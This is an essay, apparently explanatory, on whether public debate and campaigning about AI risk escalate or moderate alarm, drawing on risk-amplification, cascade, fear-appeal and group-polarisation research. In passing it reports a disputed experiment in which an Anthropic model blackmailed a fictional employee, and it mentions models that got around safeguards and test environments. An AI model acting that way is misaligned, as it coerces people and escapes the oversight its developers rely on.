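# Whether public deliberation and advocacy about AI risk escalate or moderate alarm

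## What does it mean to say that talk about AI risk escalates or moderates alarm?

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence has spread from a few research groups to newspapers, parliaments and cinemas. Observers disagree about how this talk affects its audience. Some think it frightens people far more than the danger warrants, while others think most people are still much too calm and that more talk is the remedy. Political theorists who study citizens' assemblies expect ordinary people to reach sensible views if they have time and fair information, whether or not they end up more worried. Some AI researchers complain that talk of human extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist.

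"Escalate" and "moderate" can each describe several different changes, and a conversation can cause one of them without the others, so the claim that talk about AI risk escalates alarm may not conflict with the claim that it moderates alarm.

### Where people talk, and about what

Much of the longest-running discussion takes place in online forums such as LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and the Effective Altruism Forum. People go there because the subject already interests them, and they argue at length, often about tactics. In 2026, PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, posted an appeal for funds on LessWrong titled *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. In the comments, a director of its Australian branch guessed that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about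 other grievances over AI. Another commenter passed on a worry that skilled politicians or the AI companies would capture any public pressure the movement built.

In a citizens' assembly, by contrast, the organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, counts the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI among a growing number of American attempts to bring the public into AI policy. Companies have tried something similar, including Meta, which ran deliberations with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab while Rose worked at the company.

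Campaigns are another kind of talk about AI risk, and their organisers aim to persuade. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was only twenty-two words long because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with the editor John Mecklin. More recently, campaigners have sought a mass audience. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people), pays popular video makers to cover the subject. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on ControlAI's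 own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views, while an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

A claim about cause and effect that is true in one of these settings may be false in the others. A forum member chose to join and may have arrived worried. An assembly member was selected by lottery and heard several sides over days. The viewer of a sponsored video heard one side for a few minutes.

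The dangers under discussion also vary widely, and include fraud, invasion of privacy, biased decisions, false information, lost jobs, harm to mental health and the environmental cost of data centres. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, the worries in newspapers were mostly about copyright and students cheating on essays. The most extreme danger is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The usual argument for it does not assume that a machine would hate people. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence would more likely destroy humanity because it was very competent and had goals that conflicted with ours. Someone who says that AI worries them may therefore mean scam calls or human extinction, and answers to a survey that asks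 only about "AI" don't show which.

### Concern, alarm and panic

Concern is how worried a person says they are about a risk, and researchers usually measure it with a survey question. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, surveyed 403 Americans for *What concerns people about AI*. Participants rated sixteen possible worries, shown in random order, on a scale that began at "Not at all concerned". Answers to such questions depend on the wording. When asked in general terms about AI's effects, participants expressed about half a point more concern for society than for their own lives, on a scale that ended at 5.

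Alarm is strong concern combined with a sense of urgency. A person can take a danger seriously and still feel no pressure to do anything about it this year. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of registered American voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct and 6 per cent named AI among their top two issues. Noah Wilson, who wants more public outreach, draws the same distinction on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that people are open to regulating AI but do not yet regard it as a crisis. Describing people as alarmed does not imply that their alarm is justified or unjustified.

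Panic is fear that overrides judgement and leads to flight or other self-defeating behaviour. Writers on AI use the word much more loosely. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote in February 2023 that "panic is necessary" because people cannot deal with a threat to the whole species without getting worked up. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, his critics Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) quote the passage as an admission and add that he suggested vandalising company headquarters. But Hoel wanted the fear to serve a political programme, so most of what he asked for was alarm rather than panic. The sociologists' term "moral panic" refers to a public reaction that the speaker judges out of proportion to the threat, so anyone who applies it to AI has already taken a view on how big the threat is.

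### Three things that talk can change

Suppose five people estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in their lifetimes at 2, 5, 10, 40 and 43 per cent, a mean of 20. (An estimate is a belief rather than a feeling, and a calm person may well give a high number, but numbers make the point easy to see.) The five then spend a weekend discussing the subject.

If the five estimates on Sunday are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 per cent, the mean is still 20, so by that measure the talk neither raised nor lowered concern. But the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has narrowed from 41 points on Friday to 4. If each person's estimate instead rises by ten points, to 12, 15, 20, 50 and 53, the mean rises to 30 and the gap stays at 41 points. Someone who reports only the mean would miss the narrowing in the first case, and someone who reports only the gap would miss the rise in the second.

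The problem gets worse when a pollster reports the number of people above some threshold, as many polls do, instead of the average. On the weekend when the five converge, the number of worried people rises from two to five if "worried" means an estimate above 15 per cent, but falls from two to none if it means an estimate above 25 per cent. A reporter could honestly describe the same weekend as a rise or a fall in alarm. On the weekend when everyone's estimate rises by ten points, the number above 25 per cent doesn't change.

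The level of concern and the spread of views describe the group, but judging whether its concern fits the evidence requires some idea of what the evidence supports. The last two columns of the table show how far the five members' estimates are, on average, from the estimate a careful reading of the evidence would support, assuming that estimate is 5 per cent in one column and 40 per cent in the other.

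| | Mean | Highest minus lowest | Average error if the evidence supports 5% | Average error if the evidence supports 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 20 | 41 | 16.2 | 21.2 |
| After converging | 20 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| After each rises by ten | 30 | 41 | 25 | 19.2 |

If everyone's estimate rises by ten points, the group moves well away from the evidence when the answer is 5 and slightly closer to it when the answer is 40. The people, the conversation and the change in their opinions are the same in both cases. Agreeing on 20 barely helps in either case, because 20 is far from both answers.

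All three outcomes also have to be measured separately for each risk. A campaign may raise concern about extinction, lower concern about bias in hiring software and leave concern about fraud unchanged. A single figure for "concern about AI" would hide these differences.

### Four accounts of what the talk does

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, argue that advocacy inflates fear. In a paper with Taylor Barkley, they call the reaction to AI a technopanic, Thierer's term for an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technology. They accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue reasonably, but they object to fear appeals and exaggerated threats, which they say crowd out reasoned deliberation and can push politicians into rules that discourage or stop useful inventions. They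 also think the people spreading the fear have something to gain, and they distinguish "Panic-as-a-Business", in which activists say that a godlike AI will wipe everyone out and all resources should go to preventing it, from "AI Panic Marketing", in which companies advertise their product by stressing how fearsome it is.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the case more fiercely in an essay for his firm a16z on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, *Fortune*). He describes moral panic as a "social contagion" that has accompanied every important technology from electric lighting to the internet. He accepts that it may start from a legitimate concern, but argues that it inflates the concern into hysteria and so makes serious problems harder to confront. He borrows an economists' story about American Prohibition, in which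 sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. He says AI has both kinds of campaigner and that the bootleggers usually win.

If these writers are right, we would expect people who hear the campaigners to become more worried than the evidence warrants, and lawmakers to seek harsher rules. It is less clear that the general public would have to become terrified. Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, a directory entry for Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, reproduces a summary in which she says that years of extinction stories "failed to resonate" with the public. On her view, the stories can do damage by influencing journalists, officials and a few radicalised activists, even if the average voter is unconcerned. An opinion poll that found no change would therefore not refute her, though it would count somewhat against Andreessen's picture of contagion.

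Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares and the campaign groups make the opposite complaint, that the public is complacent. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should shut down all large training runs and be willing to enforce the ban by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. Someone who believes the alternative is everyone's death will wonder why so few people are alarmed. ControlAI argues in its funding proposal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), that nobody has told them about the danger. Its staff have held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, and report that nobody had explained extinction risk to most of them before. They say a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone over. They expect little organised resistance, because almost nobody wants to die and the issue need not divide left from right.

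PauseAI's explanation, in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, is more psychological. The group argues that people meet the idea with ridicule and denial because it conflicts with their belief that somebody competent is in charge and that life will go on as normal. Fear often comes only after long thought, if it comes at all. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded), Soares argues that listeners pick up on social cues. They treat the worry as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat the threat as obvious and serious if the speaker does.

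If this account is right, plain information will raise concern that was too low and bring it closer to what the evidence supports, but concern alone will achieve little. PauseAI reports in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but could not act without public support. ControlAI speaks only about extinction because it says a vague dislike of AI is insufficient and sometimes harmful, since it leads to weak measures that don't address superintelligence. Some people who share ControlAI's fears think its plan is dangerous. One commenter on the proposal replied that earlier warnings had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could start an arms race in the same way.

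James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks public deliberation should not aim for a particular level of worry. In his Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing papers, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think under good conditions for deliberation. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, take a similar view. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), they propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast AI should advance. They are not neutral about the danger, and they call the race between laboratories and between governments a trap that needs a way out, but they would let representative citizens set the pace rather than the most forceful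 campaigners.

This view mostly makes predictions about how people reach their opinions. After a well-run deliberation, they should know more, give reasons they can defend to people who disagree, and change their minds when the information warrants it. Their concern could go up or down, though some supporters of public participation expect it to go down. Rose thinks that channelling public worry into the design of AI will "ease anxiety" and boost adoption, and cites Tang's figures for Taiwan, where citizens' trust rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. But trust in institutions is different from worry about a technology, so people could leave an assembly trusting their government more even if they liked AI less.

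Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, AI researchers known for their work on the harms of large language models, object more to what the alarm is about than to how much of it there is. When the letter calling for a six-month pause came out in 2023, they and two colleagues replied that it focused on imaginary futures and ignored people whom companies were already hurting through exploited labour, data taken without consent and a flood of synthetic text and images. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that attention to extinction distracts from harms that anyone can observe today, and would dismiss long-range forecasts made with little confidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds in *The AGI Mythology* that companies put the promise of imminent human-level AI at the centre of their pitch to investors.

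Talk about extinction from AI could draw attention away from present harms in two ways. People who hear about extinction may care less about discrimination or fraud, which an experimenter can test by showing extinction warnings to only some participants and then asking all of them about present harms. Or people's private worries may stay the same while newspapers, foundations and legislators spend their limited time on extinction. A survey would not detect that shift, so researchers would have to count articles, grants and bills.

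The camps overlap in places. Weiss-Blatt (2023), in *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business*, also accuses the alarmists of distracting people from "the real issues", a criticism similar to Gebru's. But Andreessen's list of overblown fears includes misinformation, hate speech and inequality, which are close to the harms that Gebru and Bender want people to take more seriously. He would still see a panic if the public forgot about extinction and grew angry about biased software.

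### Why a moderate view need not be a correct one

"Moderate" can be a verb meaning to calm or an adjective describing a position in the middle, and the two are easy to confuse. A person who goes from 2 to 18 per cent has moved towards the middle of the group in the example above but has become much more worried. Becoming calmer or moving towards the middle doesn't necessarily make a person's view more accurate.

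This would hardly matter for many risks, because accident records or trials show roughly how large the danger is. Existential risk from AI has no such evidence, and informed people give wildly different estimates. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues read Yudkowsky as putting the chance of human survival at zero. They also cite a *New York Times* profile of Anthropic in which employees shared a prediction of a 20 per cent chance of imminent doom. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, which implies that the chance of it is about zero. The midpoint between zero and certainty is 50 per cent, a figure that no evidence supports and most people would find terrifying.

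Where the middle lies depends on who counts as an expert. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, attacks a documentary for presenting Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as if they had equal standing. ControlAI makes the opposite complaint, that many researchers at AI companies fear extinction in private but keep quiet in public, so their public statements make expert opinion seem too reassuring. Whoever writes the briefing papers for a citizens' assembly has to take some view of this dispute, and the opinions of participants who settle near the centre of what they heard will partly reflect that choice.

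It is sometimes possible to judge whether concern fits the evidence. People who disagree about the chance of extinction can still check the smaller claims on which the argument rests. In the same review, Weiss-Blatt disputes the film's account of an experiment in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee. An interviewee says the model learned to do this on its own, but Weiss-Blatt says the researchers went through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. This dispute has a factual answer because it concerns what happened in a laboratory. Researchers can also test whether people understood what they heard, and whether their worry responds to new evidence or only to repetition.

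The evidence about AI risk also changes over time. When Andreessen wrote in 2023, he could complain that the believers had no testable hypothesis. By September 2026, Landemore and Tang could point to AI models that had begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments, and to more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who had asked Washington to back an international slowdown. How much those facts should change anyone's estimate of the risk is disputed. But they make any rise in concern over those three years harder to interpret, since a person who grew more worried may have been responding to a campaign or just to the news. Distinguishing these explanations requires a control group of comparable people who lived through the same events and answered the same questions but didn't hear the campaign.

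## How could public discussion amplify or dampen concern about a risk?

Long before ChatGPT, researchers studying nuclear accidents, chemical waste, smoking and similar hazards tried to explain why the public worries a great deal about some dangers and hardly at all about others. Their explanations differ on how one person's worry affects another's. A listener may take other people's alarm as evidence, or pretend to share it for fear of disapproval. A frightening message may push someone to act, and a person absorbed by one danger may have no attention left for a second.

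### From an event to its ripples

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why hazards that technical experts considered minor sometimes caused enormous public reactions. They used a model from communications theory in which a message travels from a source to a receiver through a series of transmitters, each of which strengthens some parts of the message and weakens or drops others.

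The process starts with an event, such as an accident, the discovery of pollution or a report of harm to someone. Most people don't experience the event themselves but receive a signal, meaning information about it, through "amplification stations". These include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and friends and colleagues. People at each station select a small part of the information they receive, work out what it implies and attach their own values to it. If Weiss-Blatt is right about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the documentary she reviewed is an example of this selection.

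Ordinary conversation can amplify concern about a risk, as the media can. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which perceived risk grew as people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain.

Kasperson and colleagues name four features of information that affect concern about a risk: how much of it there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what associations its words carry. Heavy coverage can raise concern whether or not it is accurate. Dispute can too, because people who watch experts argue may conclude that nobody understands the hazard. The researchers doubt that reassuring claims cancel out frightening ones even in balanced coverage, and cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. If that is generally true, even a fair briefing could leave members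 of a citizens' assembly more worried than before.

People also react to what they think an event means for the future. A train crash may kill many passengers but disturb few people beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more concern if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control.

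Finally, people act on their conclusions, and their actions have secondary effects on sales, property values, regulation and trust. The researchers compare these effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25 per cent. Secondary effects can also change the physical danger. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

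### How the same steps make a risk look smaller

The same process can also attenuate concern. The researchers' examples included smoking, driving without a seat belt, and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Radon causes no explosion or evacuation, so reporters have little to report and neighbours have little to discuss. The secondary effect is that householders who hear nothing about radon don't test their houses, and the exposure continues.

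Collisions with deer are a similar case. About 500,000 of them killed 100 Americans in 1996, yet the media seldom mentioned them while repeatedly covering industrial waste dumps (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*).

Public discussion can amplify some aspects of a hazard while dampening others. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were already anxious about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard about cancer from food and water but not from the air. The officials who assessed the risk began this filtering before any reporter was involved.

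Kasperson and colleagues see some dampening of concern as necessary, because people meet so many risks in a day that they could not cope if they took every one seriously.

### Amplified compared with what?

Critics object that the word "amplification" assumes a true level of risk that the public then exaggerates. The framework does seem to invite this reading, because it starts from risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts". Roger Kasperson used almost the same starting point 25 years later in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012), where he wrote about events that experts assess as relatively minor but that cause strong public concern.

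But the 1988 paper rejects the distinction between a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. It argues that experts usually consider only the probability of harm multiplied by its size, while the public also cares about whether people chose the risk, who bears it and whether the institutions in charge are competent. The Three Mile Island accident was unlikely to kill anybody through radiation, but it crippled the company that owned the plant and imposed huge costs on the whole nuclear industry. An analysis that counted only deaths would have missed those effects. On this view, amplification can correct an expert assessment that was too narrow.

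The reply is only partly successful. It shows that experts may leave things out, but anyone who says a risk has been amplified still has to say what they are comparing it with. Two comparisons are defensible. The first compares the signal at successive stations, such as a laboratory's report and the headline about it, and requires no view about the size of the danger. The second uses expert opinion as a reference point without claiming that it is correct. Although this works tolerably for cheese, it works badly for extinction from AI because experts disagree so widely about it.

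The framework also allows any station to strengthen or weaken any signal, so it can fit almost any outcome after the fact. The paper that proposed it called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks would cause a public controversy. Cascade theories are narrower and more specific about when one person's worry should spread to another.

### Learning from other people's alarm

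People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. The economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein argue that this habit can reinforce itself in public discussion through a process they call an availability cascade. Each time people repeat a fear, it becomes easier to recall and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. People agree with others in this process both because they want to learn from them and because they want to keep their approval.

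The first motive produces an informational cascade, and a small calculation shows how reasonable people can become part of one. Suppose a chemical spill in a town is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Each resident privately finds one clue, which is right two times in three. The residents then take turns saying "dangerous" or "harmless", each having heard the earlier speakers' conclusions but not their clues. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a resident goes by their own clue.

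The odds that the spill is dangerous start at 1 to 1. An alarming clue appears with probability 2/3 if the spill is dangerous and 1/3 if it is harmless, so it doubles the odds of danger. A calming clue halves them.

The first resident finds an alarming clue and says "dangerous". The second also says "dangerous", and everybody can infer that her clue was alarming, because a calming one would have put her at even odds and she would have gone by it. Two alarming clues make the odds 4 to 1. The third resident has a calming clue, which leaves him with

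1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or odds of 2 to 1, which is a probability of 2/3.

The third resident should therefore say "dangerous" even though his own clue suggests otherwise. The fourth resident learns nothing from his answer, since he would have said "dangerous" whatever his clue was. She is in the same position he was in, so she also says "dangerous", and so does everyone after her.

If the spill is harmless, the chance that the first two residents both find alarming clues and start a false alarm is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The chance that both find calming clues is 4/9. The chance that they disagree is also 4/9, in which case their clues cancel and the third resident starts afresh. This repeats with each new pair until a pair agrees, so the chance that the town ends in a false alarm is 1/9 divided by 5/9 (the chance that a pair agrees), or one in five.

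That is a poor result, because if 101 residents each wrote down their own clue in a secret ballot, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

The same process can produce false calm as easily as false alarm. If the spill is dangerous, the first two residents both find calming clues with probability 1/9. A third resident with an alarming clue should then put the chance of danger at only 1/3 and say "harmless". Overall, when the spill is dangerous, the town ends in false calm one time in five. Kuran and Sunstein say that this process can discourage governments from acting on serious dangers and lead to large numbers of early deaths.

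These cascades break easily because they rest on little information. In the example, the odds stay at 4 to 1 whether three people have spoken or three hundred. If the third resident mentions that his clue was calming, instead of giving only his conclusion, the odds fall to 2 to 1. A fourth resident with a calming clue is then at even odds and says "harmless". Someone with much better information can also break the cascade. A toxicologist who is right nine times in ten and finds no danger should divide the odds by nine. That leaves the chance of danger at about 31 per cent, so she will say "harmless".

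Unlike the residents in the example, real people probably treat repeated claims as independent evidence. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repetition alone made a statement seem more valid. A listener who counted ten alarmed neighbours as ten independent clues would reach odds of 1,024 to 1, when the evidence supports 4 to 1. Fear can grow with every additional voice only if listeners double count in this way or receive new evidence.

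### Saying what other people want to hear

In a reputational cascade, people change what they say without necessarily changing what they think. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a waste spill after which ambitious journalists and politicians denounce the company responsible. The first people to notice join in because it makes them look virtuous. As the criticism gets louder, more people notice it, and those with doubts keep quiet because they would have to justify themselves at length if they spoke up. An official who thinks the spill is harmless may avoid saying so in case the public later decides otherwise. Kuran and Sunstein compare this caution to buying insurance.

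People who pretend to share a concern can come to believe it is justified. For example, a resident who thinks her neighbours are overreacting may at first meet others who agree and read sceptical editorials. As the sceptics fall silent, she hears fewer reasons for her view and may eventually wonder whether she has missed something obvious.

Social pressure can also suppress alarm. In Kuran and Sunstein's example, if listeners treat people who stress the gravity of climate change as fanatics, others who agree will hide their opinion, and collective action will take longer. Soares advises people to speak about AI without embarrassment, and ControlAI claims that many researchers at AI companies privately fear extinction. Both assume that people are hiding their concern in this way. If they are right, those researchers should express more concern in anonymous surveys than in public, whereas they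 should express less if a reputational cascade is inflating alarm.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to set off cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They can be activists, officials, journalists or companies. Business groups, for example, publicise the most extravagant damages awards to win support for changing the law. Kuran and Sunstein think that many, perhaps most, of these campaigners more or less believe what they say. They mention the stories about suicide that American media run each Christmas, based partly on information from crisis hotlines. The suicide rate is not unusually high then, but it is a good time to raise money. The people who run the hotlines want to save lives, and the donations may well save more lives than are lost because of the publicity.

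A cascade can begin with a sincere person, spread a falsehood and still do some good. It can also overcome apathy about a real problem. Weiss-Blatt and Andreessen may be right that campaigners spread fear of AI by these methods but wrong that the fear is exaggerated, because true claims can spread the same way as false ones.

A cascade can occur within a single group whose members mostly talk among themselves and distrust outsiders. The group may end up closer to the truth than everyone else or further from it. From outside, a local cascade could look like group polarisation, but it could also move a group away from its original leaning if the first few speakers happened to be unusual for the group.

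### Messages designed to frighten

A campaigner can also try to persuade each listener directly with a fear appeal, a message that stresses the harm people will suffer unless they do what it recommends. Many practitioners think such messages backfire. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to try to specify when they would.

According to Witte, listeners first consider the threat, meaning how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial. If it seems serious, they consider efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they are capable of taking it. Those who think they can protect themselves try to control the danger, while those who think they can't try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the messenger. PauseAI's description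 of people who meet the idea of extinction with ridicule and denial fits this last group well.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. All the studies were experiments that compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one or with none. On average, the more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations closer to its position (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This effect is modest, and means that a random person who saw the more frightening message would be closer to its position than a random person from the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time.

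Witte was right that efficacy matters. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people that they could act or that acting would help, and 0.21 when it did not. Because the effect was positive in both cases, the results contradict the stronger claim that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them do the opposite of what the message recommends. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (difference −0.05, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24).

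Messages that emphasised only how severe a danger was changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was not clearly different from zero. Messages that also emphasised the listener's own risk changed all three. Appeals for a single action, such as a vaccination, worked about twice as well as appeals for a lasting change of habits. It is easy to stress severity when warning about AI, but harder to explain what one listener could do about superintelligence. A request to write once to a legislator would probably work better than a request to join a movement.

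These comparisons between kinds of message need some caution because the messages also differed in subject and audience from study to study. More than half the samples consisted of university students, and nearly four in five studies measured the result within a day. Most covered topics such as smoking, safe driving and cancer screening, where experts agree about the danger and listeners can reduce their own risk. Experiments with warnings about AI are needed to show whether the result applies to a disputed danger that no individual can avoid alone.

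### Does one worry push out another?

The psychologist Elke Weber suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. If so, Gebru and Bender would have good reason to fear that talk of extinction reduces concern about the harms AI already causes. A war or a recession could also lower concern about AI, even if nobody changed their mind about the technology.

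Researchers could test the idea during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suddenly gave almost everyone a new worry. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes the abstract of a study of climate discussions on Twitter from 2019 to 2021. As COVID cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less negative, fearful and angry, which the researchers took as support for the hypothesis. Some early surveys in the United States and Britain also suggested this, but their samples were small, according to the British Psychological Society.

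Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), however, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that their concern about climate change had diminished. Their rating of how serious the problem was dropped slightly, and the other measures did not change, as Anthropocene Magazine's *What happens to climate concern in a global pandemic* (2021) reported. The study had no control group, because the pandemic affected everyone in Britain. Something else may therefore have raised concern about the climate while COVID lowered it, although a strong crowding-out effect should still have been visible.

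*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to reconcile these findings. As worry about COVID rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about them. The tweets fit this account, because a tweet shows what someone chose to write about that day, not everything that worries them. The evidence therefore favours a limit on attention over a limit on worry. For AI, this makes it more plausible that talk of extinction takes up newspaper space and legislators' time than that it makes people care less about fraud or discrimination. It also means that a fall in news coverage or online discussion is poor evidence that the public has calmed down.

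### What each mechanism needs

Several of these mechanisms could produce the same rise in concern, so a before-and-after survey alone cannot tell them apart. But they require different conditions, and a different result would be evidence against each one.

| Mechanism | Conditions it needs | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Social amplification or attenuation | People learn about the hazard second-hand, and the signal changes as others pass it on | People who read the original report are just as worried as people who heard about it through others |
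| Informational cascade | People have little reliable information of their own, and hear earlier speakers' conclusions but not their evidence | Opinions stay the same after people share their evidence |
| Reputational cascade | People care what their audience thinks and expect it to reward one view | Anonymous answers match public statements |
| Fear appeal | The threat seems serious; the effect is larger if people think it could affect them and that they can do something useful about it | People who saw the warning respond no differently from a control group |
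| Finite pool of worry | Worry about one threat rises, and total worry cannot rise with it | Worry about other threats holds steady |

An online forum shows comments in order, often with names and votes attached, so it is prone to both informational and reputational cascades unless members have good information of their own and explain their reasoning. A Deliberative Poll should weaken informational cascades because it gives participants better information and asks them to explain their views. Its confidential final questionnaire should limit reputational cascades. But participants still speak in front of each other in small groups, and they all read the same briefing papers, so an error in those papers would reach everyone even without a cascade.

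## Do groups become more extreme when they deliberate?

An informational cascade can move a group in either direction, depending on who speaks first. Group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction it already leaned, is more predictable. A group that starts out somewhat worried about AI risk should end up more worried, and a doubtful group more doubtful. It matters whether this happens in all groups or only in like-minded ones, because members of a forum about AI risk may already share a view, while a Deliberative Poll mixes people who don't.

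### From the "risky shift" to a law

In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise fictional characters who had to choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a bigger reward. After discussing the choices in groups, people recommended more risk than they had alone. Psychologists called this the "risky shift", according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

The name "risky shift" was too narrow, because groups became more cautious on some choices. The direction depended on which way the members leaned before they talked. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern on topics that involved no risk. French school students who already admired President de Gaulle admired him more after discussing him, and their poor opinion of Americans got worse.

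Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, generalized the pattern to political and legal discussion. But he expects a group to move towards the middle if it contains equally large opposing camps whose members listen to each other and don't cling to their positions, so such a group becoming more moderate doesn't contradict his law.

### Pooled arguments and social comparison

One explanation is that people in a group hear arguments that are new to them, and most of these favour the side the group already leans towards. Suppose there are six arguments for worrying about a new technology and three against. Three friends each know two of the arguments for worry and one against, with no overlap, so each starts with one more argument for worry than against. Once they share what they know, each has three more for than against.

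If every argument for worry doubles the odds of danger and every argument against halves them, each friend starts at 2 to 1 (a probability of 67 per cent) and ends at 8 to 1 (89 per cent). They all become more worried, even though nobody copies or bullies anybody and each weighs the arguments sensibly.

Whether the friends also became more accurate depends on which arguments they left out. If those nine arguments are the only ones, they are better informed. But if there are three more arguments against worry that none of them had heard, the full set is evenly balanced, and the conversation moved them further from that balance. A briefing paper that included the missing three would bring them back to even odds, less worried than when they arrived. But an organiser might get the same result by adding three weak arguments just to make the numbers equal.

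The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think that they hold their group's values at least as firmly as the other members do. For example, a woman might rate her worry at 6 out of 10 and consider herself more concerned than most. If she learns that everyone else in the room says 7, she may move to 8 to stay more concerned than they are, even though she has heard no new argument. Unlike in a reputational cascade, she may sincerely change her mind.

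Psychologists argued for years about whether persuasive arguments or social comparison made groups more extreme. Sanders and Baron claimed in 1977 that both were involved, and that comparison motivated the shift while arguments helped it along. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* rejected their criticism and maintained that comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient. The dispute matters to anyone organising a discussion, because balanced briefing papers should help if the trouble is a lopsided set of arguments, but would do little if people shift because they compare themselves with others.

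Some shifts don't depend on a group's starting view. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members, and found that juries systematically awarded more than the median sum their members had favoured before deliberating. They attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favours arguments for higher awards. If arguments for alarm have a similar advantage, as Weinberg's remark about "unscaring" people suggests, discussion could frighten even a group with no initial leaning. To distinguish this effect from group polarisation, researchers need to study groups that start out unworried.

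### Boulder and Colorado Springs

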